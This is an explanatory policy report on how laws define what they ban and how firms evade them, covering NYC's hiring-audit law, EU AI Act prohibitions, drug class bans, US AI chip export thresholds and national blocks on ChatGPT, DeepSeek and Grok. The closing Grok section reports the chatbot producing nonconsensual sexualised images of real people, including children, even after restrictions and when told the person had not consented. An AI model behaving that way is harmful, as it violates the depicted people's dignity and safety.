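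Counting the people who see an ad instead of its impressions also has a drawback. Someone looking for a flat may need to see an ad several times before acting on it, so showing it to each person once does not necessarily give equal access. A regulator could require both measures, but the rule would be more complicated.

Levelling down is harder to prevent. The researchers suggest a rule that VRS must not reduce an ad's total impressions, but applying it requires knowing how many the ad would have received without VRS. Meta could find out by leaving a small random sample of ads uncorrected. The people who might have seen those ads would face the discrimination the rule is supposed to prevent, so a regulator would have to decide how large a sample to allow and for how long.

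Even a good measure of who an ad reaches would not measure access to housing, which fair housing law is meant to protect. None of these studies tracked who contacted a landlord or got a home after seeing an ad. A more balanced audience should help, but a landlord can still turn people away when they call.

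## Defining the banned thing by its function

Renaming software does not exempt it from a rule that defines systems by their function, but the owner may still argue that the software does not serve the stated purpose, and outsiders may have no way to check. Even a numerical limit had the same weakness in Meta's system for balancing housing ads, which switched on only when an advertiser declared that an ad was about housing. Someone first had to decide which ads the limit applied to.

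### How an employer can put itself outside New York's law

The New York City Council passed a rule of this kind for hiring software in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits screening job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

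The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In an example from the city's rules, software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

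The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That phrase is vague, so the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined it. A tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose an employer decides whom to hire by combining a software score with an interview and references. Under the first two tests, the weights determine whether the law applies:

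| Software score | Interview | References | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes, the employer relies on nothing else |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes, the score has the most weight |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | No, the interview has equal weight |

A score that makes up half of the decision can therefore fall outside the law, even though one that makes up 40% is covered. The employer would still need an audit if it used the score alone to decide whom to interview, because the law also covers early screening. But only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give the score, and they may give it more than its official weight.

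The rules also cover a tool only if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. So a recruiter could write a points table by hand, like the fraud officer's spreadsheet in the Lantern example, and rank every applicant with it without needing an audit.

### Looking for audits at 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how much of this a job seeker could see. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and recorded anything that looked like an audit or a notice to candidates. The researchers then removed false matches and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

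Eighteen employers had published audits, 13 had published notices, and only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, decided that theirs fell outside the definition, or sent notices by email or post. Others may have used a covered tool without knowing about the law, or paid for an audit and then hidden a bad result. These cases look the same from the outside, so the researchers could count employers that complied but not those that didn't. They call this "null compliance".

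Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which rules out only the first of the three tests.

One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of the law. This is the clearest sign in the study that the law affected a practice, though the company may never have used the tools in the city. It is also unclear whether its New York applicants were better off, since no law requires employers to disclose bias among human recruiters.

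Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators generally start to suspect discrimination. Most of the tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result also had a strong reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the law could cost at most $547,500 a year in penalties, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

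A longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap between the two percentages overstates how many companies avoid the law, because not all tracking software scores people and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

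Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Tools that appeared to pass the 0.8 test could often have failed it, depending on the race or sex of the applicants whose data was missing.

### What the state auditors found

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered the law's first two years, to June 2025.

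*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt). A better hotline would have a limited effect, because rejected applicants often don't know that software scored them.

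The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. But all 32 had already published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had located. The sample therefore included only employers that had accepted, at least in practice, that the law covered them, and not any that had privately decided it did not.

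It is unclear how far the city can investigate those employers. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors considered proactive enforcement lawful but rare. Both may be partly right. The department needs no special power to read company websites, and the law lets the city go to court. But it does not mention a right to inspect an employer's software or hiring criteria.

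The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, and to consult the city's technology office more often. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is weak because the department's methods were unlikely to uncover such evidence. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

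### Predicting crime and reading emotions in the EU

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned a list of practices outright. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The list can grow, and since 2 December 2026 it has covered software that undresses people in images.

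Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime when the assessment or prediction is "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. The clause exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

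Many cases depend on the word "solely". Suppose a police force scores residents by age, address and debts, and visits those with the highest scores. The ban would cover this. If the force adds one vague report from a neighbour to each file, it could argue that it no longer relies solely on profiling. A court might dismiss the report as a token addition, but the force could not make this argument if the ban didn't include the word "solely".

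The clause also applies only to predictions about people. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System scored squares on a map, so it was probably outside the ban even though it counted suspects living nearby.

A second clause, Article 5(1)(f), bans AI that infers emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the clause as a late addition, absent from the Commission's 2021 proposal.

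The European Commission published guidelines on all the bans in February 2025. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, they define the workplace broadly, so the ban on emotion recognition also applies to recruitment and probation periods. The data can include facial expressions, voice patterns and the way someone types. But the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) stresses that the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. The clause would therefore seem to prohibit software that judges an employee's mood from her typing rhythm but allow software that judges it from the words in her emails.

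The ban's limits on place and purpose leave other ways to avoid it. A company could sell the same camera software to a shop that wants to read its customers' faces, where it would count as high-risk but could stay on the market if it met certain requirements. An employer could also describe a tool for monitoring morale as a safety measure against tired or angry drivers, which would be relabelling if the tool still reported every driver's mood to the same manager.

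The guidelines cannot settle such disputes because they are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment.

There is little evidence so far about what the bans have changed. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, 18 months after the bans themselves. In May 2026 member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them, and they told the Commission that they lacked practical experience and concrete cases. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, finished its first inspections for banned practices in September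 2026, and telemarketing was among the industries it checked, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

It is therefore too early to judge whether suppliers mostly withdrew, redesigned or renamed their products. A first step could be to compare archived product pages from before and after February 2025. If a "mood" score became a "fatigue" score, the next step would be to check whether it still used the same data and produced the same alerts.

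Some respondents to a Commission consultation wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need because it had no evidence that the high-risk rules were inadequate there. But those rules had not yet begun to apply, so evidence of how well they worked could hardly have existed.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal scholars call a command a rule if its content is fixed before people act, and a standard if a court or agency fills in the content afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares their economic costs. A rule usually takes more work to write, because someone has to settle the details in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to guess what it will mean and a court then has to decide. Rules are therefore more economical when the same question comes up often, as it does when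 thousands of employers screen applicants.

New York started with a phrase close to a standard, "substantially assist," which a court could have read to cover a score that makes up half of a hiring decision. The department replaced the phrase with a precise rule. Employers could then tell whether they were covered, but also how to stay just outside the rule. ByteDance's stake in TikTok's American business is similarly just under the legal limit. Numerical thresholds are the clearest case of this problem, but the department's rule created it without using a number.

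Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can miss its target because it is too simple, and a more detailed rule may fix that without becoming a standard. For example, the department could cover any score that has "at least as much weight" as any other criterion. That would catch the employer with the 50–50 split, but not one that gave the interview 51%. A rule covering any score that a recruiter sees before deciding would be harder to avoid, though it would cover many more tools.

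Connecticut's law uses broader wording. From October 2027 it will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" used to materially influence an employment decision, according to Cunningham and Witt. Employers cannot escape the law by adjusting a percentage, but they cannot be sure what the wording means. Until courts interpret it, cautious employers will probably comply, while bolder ones decide that their tools' output is not a substantial factor.

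Changing the wording also does little about null compliance if employers still decide privately whether the law covers them. A city could require every employer that assesses applicants with software to file a short statement explaining what the software does and, if the employer thinks the law does not apply, why. An inspector could then check a sample. This would create paperwork for employers with harmless tools, but much less than an annual audit would.

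### Catching too much

A definition broad enough to close these gaps will also cover harmless software. Many ordinary programs produce scores or classifications, so a small business might have to pay for an audit of a spreadsheet that averages test marks. New York's council tried to prevent this by listing products that would normally fall outside the law, including calculators, spreadsheets, junk email filters and antivirus software. After the first round of public comments, the department also narrowed its definition "to ensure greater focus". Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying influenced the definition, but the lobbying does not make the concern about harmless software wrong.

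One answer is to attach lighter duties to broader definitions. Connecticut's law covers many tools but requires employers to give notice rather than commission audits. The AI Act similarly bans emotion recognition in two settings and regulates it elsewhere.

Mistakes are also easier to discover in a broad law than in a narrow one. A company that has to audit a harmless spreadsheet has good reason to complain, and the regulator can then exempt it, whereas a company that a narrow law misses has no reason to tell anyone, as the silence around Local Law 144 illustrates. Legislators who are unsure what a law should cover therefore learn more by starting with a broad one and adding exemptions.

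This argument is much stronger for notices and registration than for outright bans. A company facing fines of up to €35 million may withdraw a harmless product before anyone can write an exemption, and its users may lose something valuable. Exemptions also give owners of harmful systems a category to claim, such as "safety reasons", so each exemption needs a test of what the software does.

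## Defining the banned thing by class or measured threshold

Rules on new psychoactive drugs and on AI chips rely on properties that a laboratory can measure without asking the owner, such as a drug's chemical structure or a chip's speed. An employer, by contrast, can dispute what its hiring software is for. For both drugs and chips, governments widened their definitions after producers designed around them, so we can see how long each definition lasted and what it achieved.

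### Banning a drug by name, structure or effect

A list of named drugs is easy to apply, but a chemist can change a small part of a listed molecule and sell the result legally. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compares the resulting cycle of bans and new variants to a game of "whack-a-mole".

A generic control bans a whole family of molecules. The law defines the family by a core structure and the changes allowed within it, so it also covers compounds nobody has made yet. For example, the US definition of fentanyl-related substances covers molecules that differ from fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, by one or more of five kinds of change.

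The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 controls substances by their effect, whatever their chemical structure. It covers any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it, unless the Act exempts it, as it does food, alcohol and medicines. The Act therefore defines the banned class by capability alone, whereas a generic control uses chemical structure as a measurable sign of what a drug can do.

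The United States also has an older law against "analogues", which requires prosecutors to prove that a substance resembles a banned drug in both structure and effect. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) describes how each side brings its own experts and the jury has to choose between them. The same substance counted as an analogue in two cases but not in a third. A generic control avoids that argument, but it bans some molecules whose effects nobody has tested.

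### Mephedrone under a new label

Mephedrone is a stimulant that British websites sold legally, sometimes as "plant food", until April 2010. The government then banned it along with related drugs called cathinones, so even this early ban covered a group. Websites soon offered naphyrone, under the name NRG-1, as a legal alternative, and the government banned that too on 12 July.

Many of the supposed alternatives were banned drugs with new labels. Researchers bought 17 products from 12 British websites in the six weeks after the ban. Most of the NRG-type products were recently banned cathinones, according to Lancaster University, and about 70% contained mephedrone or a related substance. A better definition would not have stopped this relabelling, because the products were already illegal.

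Mephedrone use among people aged 16 to 24 did eventually fall, from 4.4% in 2010/11 to 0.5% in 2017, a drop that *An observational study on the sub-acute effects of mephedrone* attributes "possibly partly" to the ban. Deaths followed a different pattern. Rock and colleagues looked at post-mortem drug tests reported by coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and found mephedrone in 46 deaths in 2010, 25 to 34 a year from 2011 to 2015, and seven in 2016.

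China, where many of these drugs came from, banned mephedrone and 115 other substances in October 2015. The UK's 2016 Act took effect the following May, but it exempted drugs that were already illegal, including mephedrone. China's ban therefore seems the more likely cause of the sudden drop, although the closure of British shops may have contributed.

### What the 2016 Act changed

The Act largely ended open sales. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) counted 332 retailers that had stopped selling new psychoactive substances, and most British online sellers had withdrawn them before the Act took effect. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. According to the review, the Act was probably responsible, because drug use as a whole had not fallen and people seemed no less willing to admit using the substances.

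But the review found no significant change in use among children under 16, and use in prisons continued or increased. Street dealers became the main source, particularly for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis but can be far more dangerous. New substances kept appearing, perhaps because their makers were still trying to get around other countries' laws.

The evidence on deaths conflicts. The Home Office reported a fall in England and Wales and a significant rise in Scotland. Deen, Claridge and colleagues (2021), in *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*, found that deaths in which tests detected these substances rose from 91 in the three years before the Act to 202 in the three years after it. They excluded drugs that were already illegal before the Act, such as mephedrone, which may explain part of the disagreement.

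Their totals also combine opposite trends. Deaths with new stimulants fell from 36 to eight, while deaths with synthetic cannabinoids rose from 38 to 157. The people who died after the Act were older and more often homeless. The Act seems to have worked best for casual users who bought from shops, and worst for people who already had a dealer.

Some stimulant users may have switched to cocaine, as Rock and colleagues suggest. Cocaine appeared in 502 deaths in 2015 and 1,228 in 2019. But the number had already nearly doubled between 2012 and 2015, before the Act. New stimulants had never appeared more than 114 times in a year, so even if all those users had switched, that would probably explain only a small part of the increase. The Home Office found too little evidence to tell whether the general population had switched to other drugs. For vulnerable users, it had some evidence from interviews,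 but no figures.

### A list and a class in the same market

China banned 5F-ADB and a few other synthetic cannabinoids by name in 2018, then banned synthetic cannabinoids by class in 2021. British deaths involving 5F-ADB fell from 50 in 2018 to five in 2019. Over the same period, detections of compounds that China did not ban until 2021 rose from five to 50.

In May 2021 China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class, defined by chemical structure. Detections of these drugs in British deaths fell from 112 in 2021 to 14 in 2022. Three of those 14 were of compounds outside the new definition, so producers may have found gaps in it, but on a small scale. The UK had already banned all the earlier compounds under a definition based on their effects, but that did not stop one from replacing another. This suggests that banning the drugs where they are made matters at least as much as how the ban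 is worded. The comparison covers only one full year after the ban, and Rock and colleagues did not test it statistically.

### From fentanyl to nitazenes

China's ban on fentanyl and related drugs as a class took effect on 1 May 2019. GAO found that US customs made 352 seizures of these drugs from China in the 2018 fiscal year and ten in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. But most of the drop came too early for the ban to have caused it directly, since monthly seizures had already fallen from 76 in December 2017 to three in May 2018. Sellers may have anticipated China's ban, or reacted to the United States' own class ban of February 2018.

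Meanwhile, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669, and the monthly average from all countries rose from 66 to 92. US officials said that Mexican groups were making fentanyl themselves from imported ingredients, some of them Chinese. The ban may have helped keep finished fentanyl from leaving China, but production moved to Mexico.

Laboratory counts can overstate the effect of the American class ban. In 2016 and 2017, police laboratories reported 7,058 finds of fentanyl variants that were not banned by name. They reported 787 in the next two years, a fall of 89%, but this later count excludes 11 variants that the government had listed by name shortly before the class ban. Adding back their 5,065 reports reduces the fall to 17%. Officials identified 26 new variants in the 25 months before the class ban and 12 in the 30 months after it, which is better evidence that the ban discouraged invention.

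Nitazenes are opioids whose core structure differs from fentanyl's, so neither country's fentanyl ban covered them. A Swiss company first made them in the 1950s but never sold them as medicines. Isotonitazene, the first to spread widely, appeared in 2019, according to *Nitazenes*, a review of the drugs. In Europe, police and customs seized 380 nitazene tablets in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024, according to the EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026). Reuters reported 195 deaths linked to nitazenes in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as in 2023.

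*Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* links the rise of these opioids to the class bans on fentanyl. Rock and colleagues add another possible cause, the shortage of Afghan heroin. This would better explain why nitazenes reached Britain in large numbers only in 2023, four years after China's ban. Both may have contributed, since a dealer short of heroin would look for any strong opioid that suppliers could still send.

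China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. EUDA warns that this may push the market towards yet another family, the orphines. Nine new orphines have appeared in Europe since 2024, some possibly before the ban, and were linked to 18 deaths between June 2024 and January 2026.

Class bans can also slow research. American scientists need special approval to study drugs in the most restricted category. GAO found that the government had approved all 28 who applied to work on fentanyl-related substances, but researchers complained about how long approval took. The class could include a useful medicine, such as a molecule that blocks other opioids. Congress nevertheless made the ban permanent in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The UK's much wider ban seems to have caused fewer problems.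 Critics had warned that it could cover flowers and church incense, but the Home Office knew of no harm to trade exempt from the ban.

### Chips just below the line

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule did not name any product. It covered a chip that reached two limits at once, one for processing and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later rewrote the rule and gave the processing measure its present name:

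Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 is also 4,992, so Nvidia could not lower the score by quoting a different speed. The A100 also exchanges 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, which is exactly the second limit.

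The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to lower just one. About a month after the rule came out, it announced the A800 for China, with the same processing score as the A100 but links of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, cutting the links from 900 in the H100 to 400 in the H800.

Slower links matter because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which have to keep exchanging results. But engineers can arrange the work so the chips exchange less. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

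The bureau amended the rule in October 2023. It explained that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI, Export Compliance Daily reported. According to the National Law Review, the new version dropped the test for links, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a chip under the rule.

It also added a test of "performance density", the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one large one. For example, a chip with a score of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so the rule would cover it despite its low score. To limit harm to ordinary trade, the bureau excluded some chips not meant for data centres,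 such as certain high-end gaming chips (Baker McKenzie).

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that score by the chip's area, about 814 square millimetres, gives a density of about 2.9. The limits below come from Mondaq and Export Compliance Daily.

| What the 2023 rule covers | Why the H20 escapes |
| --- | --- |
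| Score of 4,800 or more | Score too low |
| Score of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| Score from 2,400 up to 4,800, density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | Score too low by 32 |
| Score of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Density too low |

This time, Nvidia had to give up much more performance. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing score, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But the rule did not measure memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory slightly faster than the H100. Fast memory helps most when a company runs a finished model for its users.

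### Licences instead of limits

The government closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell. A few months later, officials said they would grant the licences. By the end of 2025 they were also approving the H200, whose processing score, the same as the H100's, is more than three times the 2023 limit.

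Records from a US House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Three people told The Information that the head of the bureau had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). A threshold determines which chips need a licence, but officials can still approve any of them.

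In July, the same official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the licensed chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China was also holding them back. It approved the first deliveries in August under its own import licences, and the buyers, ByteDance and Tencent, had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Chips held in data centres abroad can still train models for their Chinese owners.

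In November, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping them. That month, the US Treasury secretary said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Because the US and Chinese governments were both intervening, sales figures for 2026 are weak evidence of whether the 2023 thresholds work.

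### What producers give up to escape

| Rule | First way round it | Next rule | What it reduced | Cost to lawful work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK ban on mephedrone and related drugs, 2010 | Within weeks | Three months | Perhaps use, over several years | Unknown |
| UK ban by effect, 2016 | Street dealers, at once | None needed to cover new drugs | Open sales and young adults' use | No known harm to exempt trade |
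| Chinese ban on fentanyl drugs, 2019 | Nitazenes, the same year | Six years | Perhaps shipments from China | Unknown; the US class ban slowed some research |
| US chip limits, 2022 | About a month | One year | Speed of links, by a third or more | Lost sales of the fastest chips |
| US chip limits, 2023 | Within months | 18 months | Processing, by about 85% compared with the H100 | Lost sales, and $4.5 billion after the 2025 licence rule |

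Producers usually found a way around a rule faster than governments could respond, even when the rule covered a class. The rules differed more in how much they made producers give up. A dealer who switched from fentanyl to a nitazene still had a very strong opioid to sell. Nvidia kept all of the A100's processing power in the A800, but had to give up most of the H100's to make the H20. A threshold can therefore be useful even if every producer designs a product just below it, as long as it measures the quality that worries the regulator.

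### Why software is harder

Drugs and chips are physical goods. China's ban on synthetic cannabinoids could affect deaths in Britain because someone had to make and ship each batch. Advanced chips are even harder to copy because very few factories can make them.

An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy and rename in minutes, so a control on the producer works only until the file gets out. A class rule would make the renamed copies as illegal as the original, just as mephedrone was illegal under the NRG-1 label, but seizing one copy would not reduce the supply.

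Inspectors would also have more trouble identifying a copy of a banned model. A chemist can find mephedrone in a packet whatever its label says, but a renamed model may run on a private server where outsiders can see only its answers. Further training changes the model's file, so it no longer exactly matches the original. A chip's processing score is largely fixed when it leaves the factory, but further training can give a model new abilities after a regulator has measured it. This is a problem for any threshold, including those based on the computing power used in training.

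Training a large model from scratch still takes thousands of chips, which gives regulators something physical to control. But someone who copies a finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

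## What has happened when named AI models were restricted

Most people use large AI models through the developer's website or app, so an order to one company can cut off a whole country within hours. Governments have issued such orders against ChatGPT, Grok and Claude. They have less control over DeepSeek because its developer publishes the model for anyone to run.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. The authority's more basic objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its software, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) recounts.

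The block lasted four weeks. Before service resumed on 28 April, OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The service can fairly be described as "rebuilt with safeguards", but OpenAI did not have to retrain the model without the disputed data, and the objection about training remained.

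The authority fined OpenAI €15 million over that objection in late 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

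The court held that Italy had no power to judge OpenAI, so it did not clear the company of breaking the law. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the authority issued its emergency order, but it opened one in Ireland before the fine. The order achieved more than the long investigation, since OpenAI made its changes within weeks but never had to pay the fine.

### What the block did to programmers

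Programmers were early users of ChatGPT, and many publish their work on GitHub, so researchers could compare Italians with people in countries that had no block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub users. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy used tools that hide a user's location, such as VPNs (virtual private networks) and Tor.

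They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program. The block had almost no effect on GitHub activities that ChatGPT cannot help with, such as adding a member to a project, which makes it more likely that the block caused the fall in releases. There was also no difference on the Friday of the announcement or over the following weekend. One explanation they offer is that people working at home could set up a VPN more easily.

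Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found mixed effects in a larger sample. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout the ban. The study also lists Google's Bard as an alternative, but Google did not launch Bard in the EU until July.

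*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates the immediate fall in Italian developers' productivity at 8.7%. This probably understates the effect of losing ChatGPT, because some of the Italians in the sample still had it. If a fifth of them used a VPN and lost no productivity, the other four-fifths must have lost an average of 8.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 10.9%.

The fall of half over two days and the fall of 8.7% are hard to compare because the studies measured different things over different periods. Both studies suggest a real but short disruption, but neither measured the authority's aim, which was better protection for people whose data OpenAI had collected. Most of those people were not programmers, and some had never used ChatGPT.

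### DeepSeek and its copies

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its launch in January 2025. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the two Chinese companies behind it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) found the answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data. According to Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, the authority considered the companies' handling of data so opaque that it endangered users' fundamental rights.

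Legal commentators disagree about how long the Garante's order against DeepSeek lasts. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, treats it as final, while the blog datenschutz notizen reports that it applies until the authority completes its investigation. The Garante also asked the Italian government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

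The model itself was still easy to get. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, under a licence that let anyone host it, change it and sell access to it. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud service the day before the Italian order. In February the search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, which it said no longer followed Chinese censorship.

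Whether these copies undermine a ban depends on the risk behind it:

| Reason for the ban | Does a copy on another company's servers avoid the problem? |
| --- | --- |
| Users' data goes to companies in China | Yes, if the new host keeps the data |
| The model follows Chinese censorship | Only if someone retrains it successfully |
| The model writes insecure code or gives dangerous answers | No, unless the new host adds safeguards |

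The Garante objected to the flow of data to the two Chinese companies covered by its order. An Italian who used R1 through Microsoft sent them no data, and Microsoft had to follow the same data-protection law as any other company operating in Italy. This is therefore a poor example of relabelling, because the flow had stopped for this user even though the software was the same.

Some governments also banned DeepSeek from official devices. Texas did so on 31 January 2025, and four days later Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services. The main worry was again that official information would reach China. It is less clear whether an agency under such an order may run R1 on its own computers. An official worried about leaks could reasonably allow it, while one who distrusts the model's answers would also want to ban Perplexity's version, even though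 it has a different name and an American developer.

### Grok and images of real people

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. Some of the images showed children, according to Berry (2026) in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to Ng and Tarigan (2026) in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. The Philippines soon followed.

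ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that Malaysia restored access to Grok after about two weeks, once X had agreed to safety measures, and that Malaysia promised to watch the company closely. It also reports that Indonesia had lifted its block by then, but Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* dates Indonesia's decision to 1 February, which makes that block about three weeks long.

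Indonesia required a written commitment from X to improve the service and obey the country's laws. Republic World (2026) reported that X told the ministry it had already restricted some features. Carmona (2026) writes that the restored access to Grok is subject to strict conditions.

X's restrictions on Grok did not fully work. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and colleagues and still got sexualised images, in some cases after telling it that the person had not consented. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results do not show what Grok would have done in countries that had blocked it, such as Indonesia, where X may have applied stricter limits.

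Several other governments, including Britain's, were also putting pressure on X, so what did change cannot be attributed to the Asian blocks alone. The blocks also applied to only one chatbot, while many smaller apps exist only to make fake nude images from photos of people.

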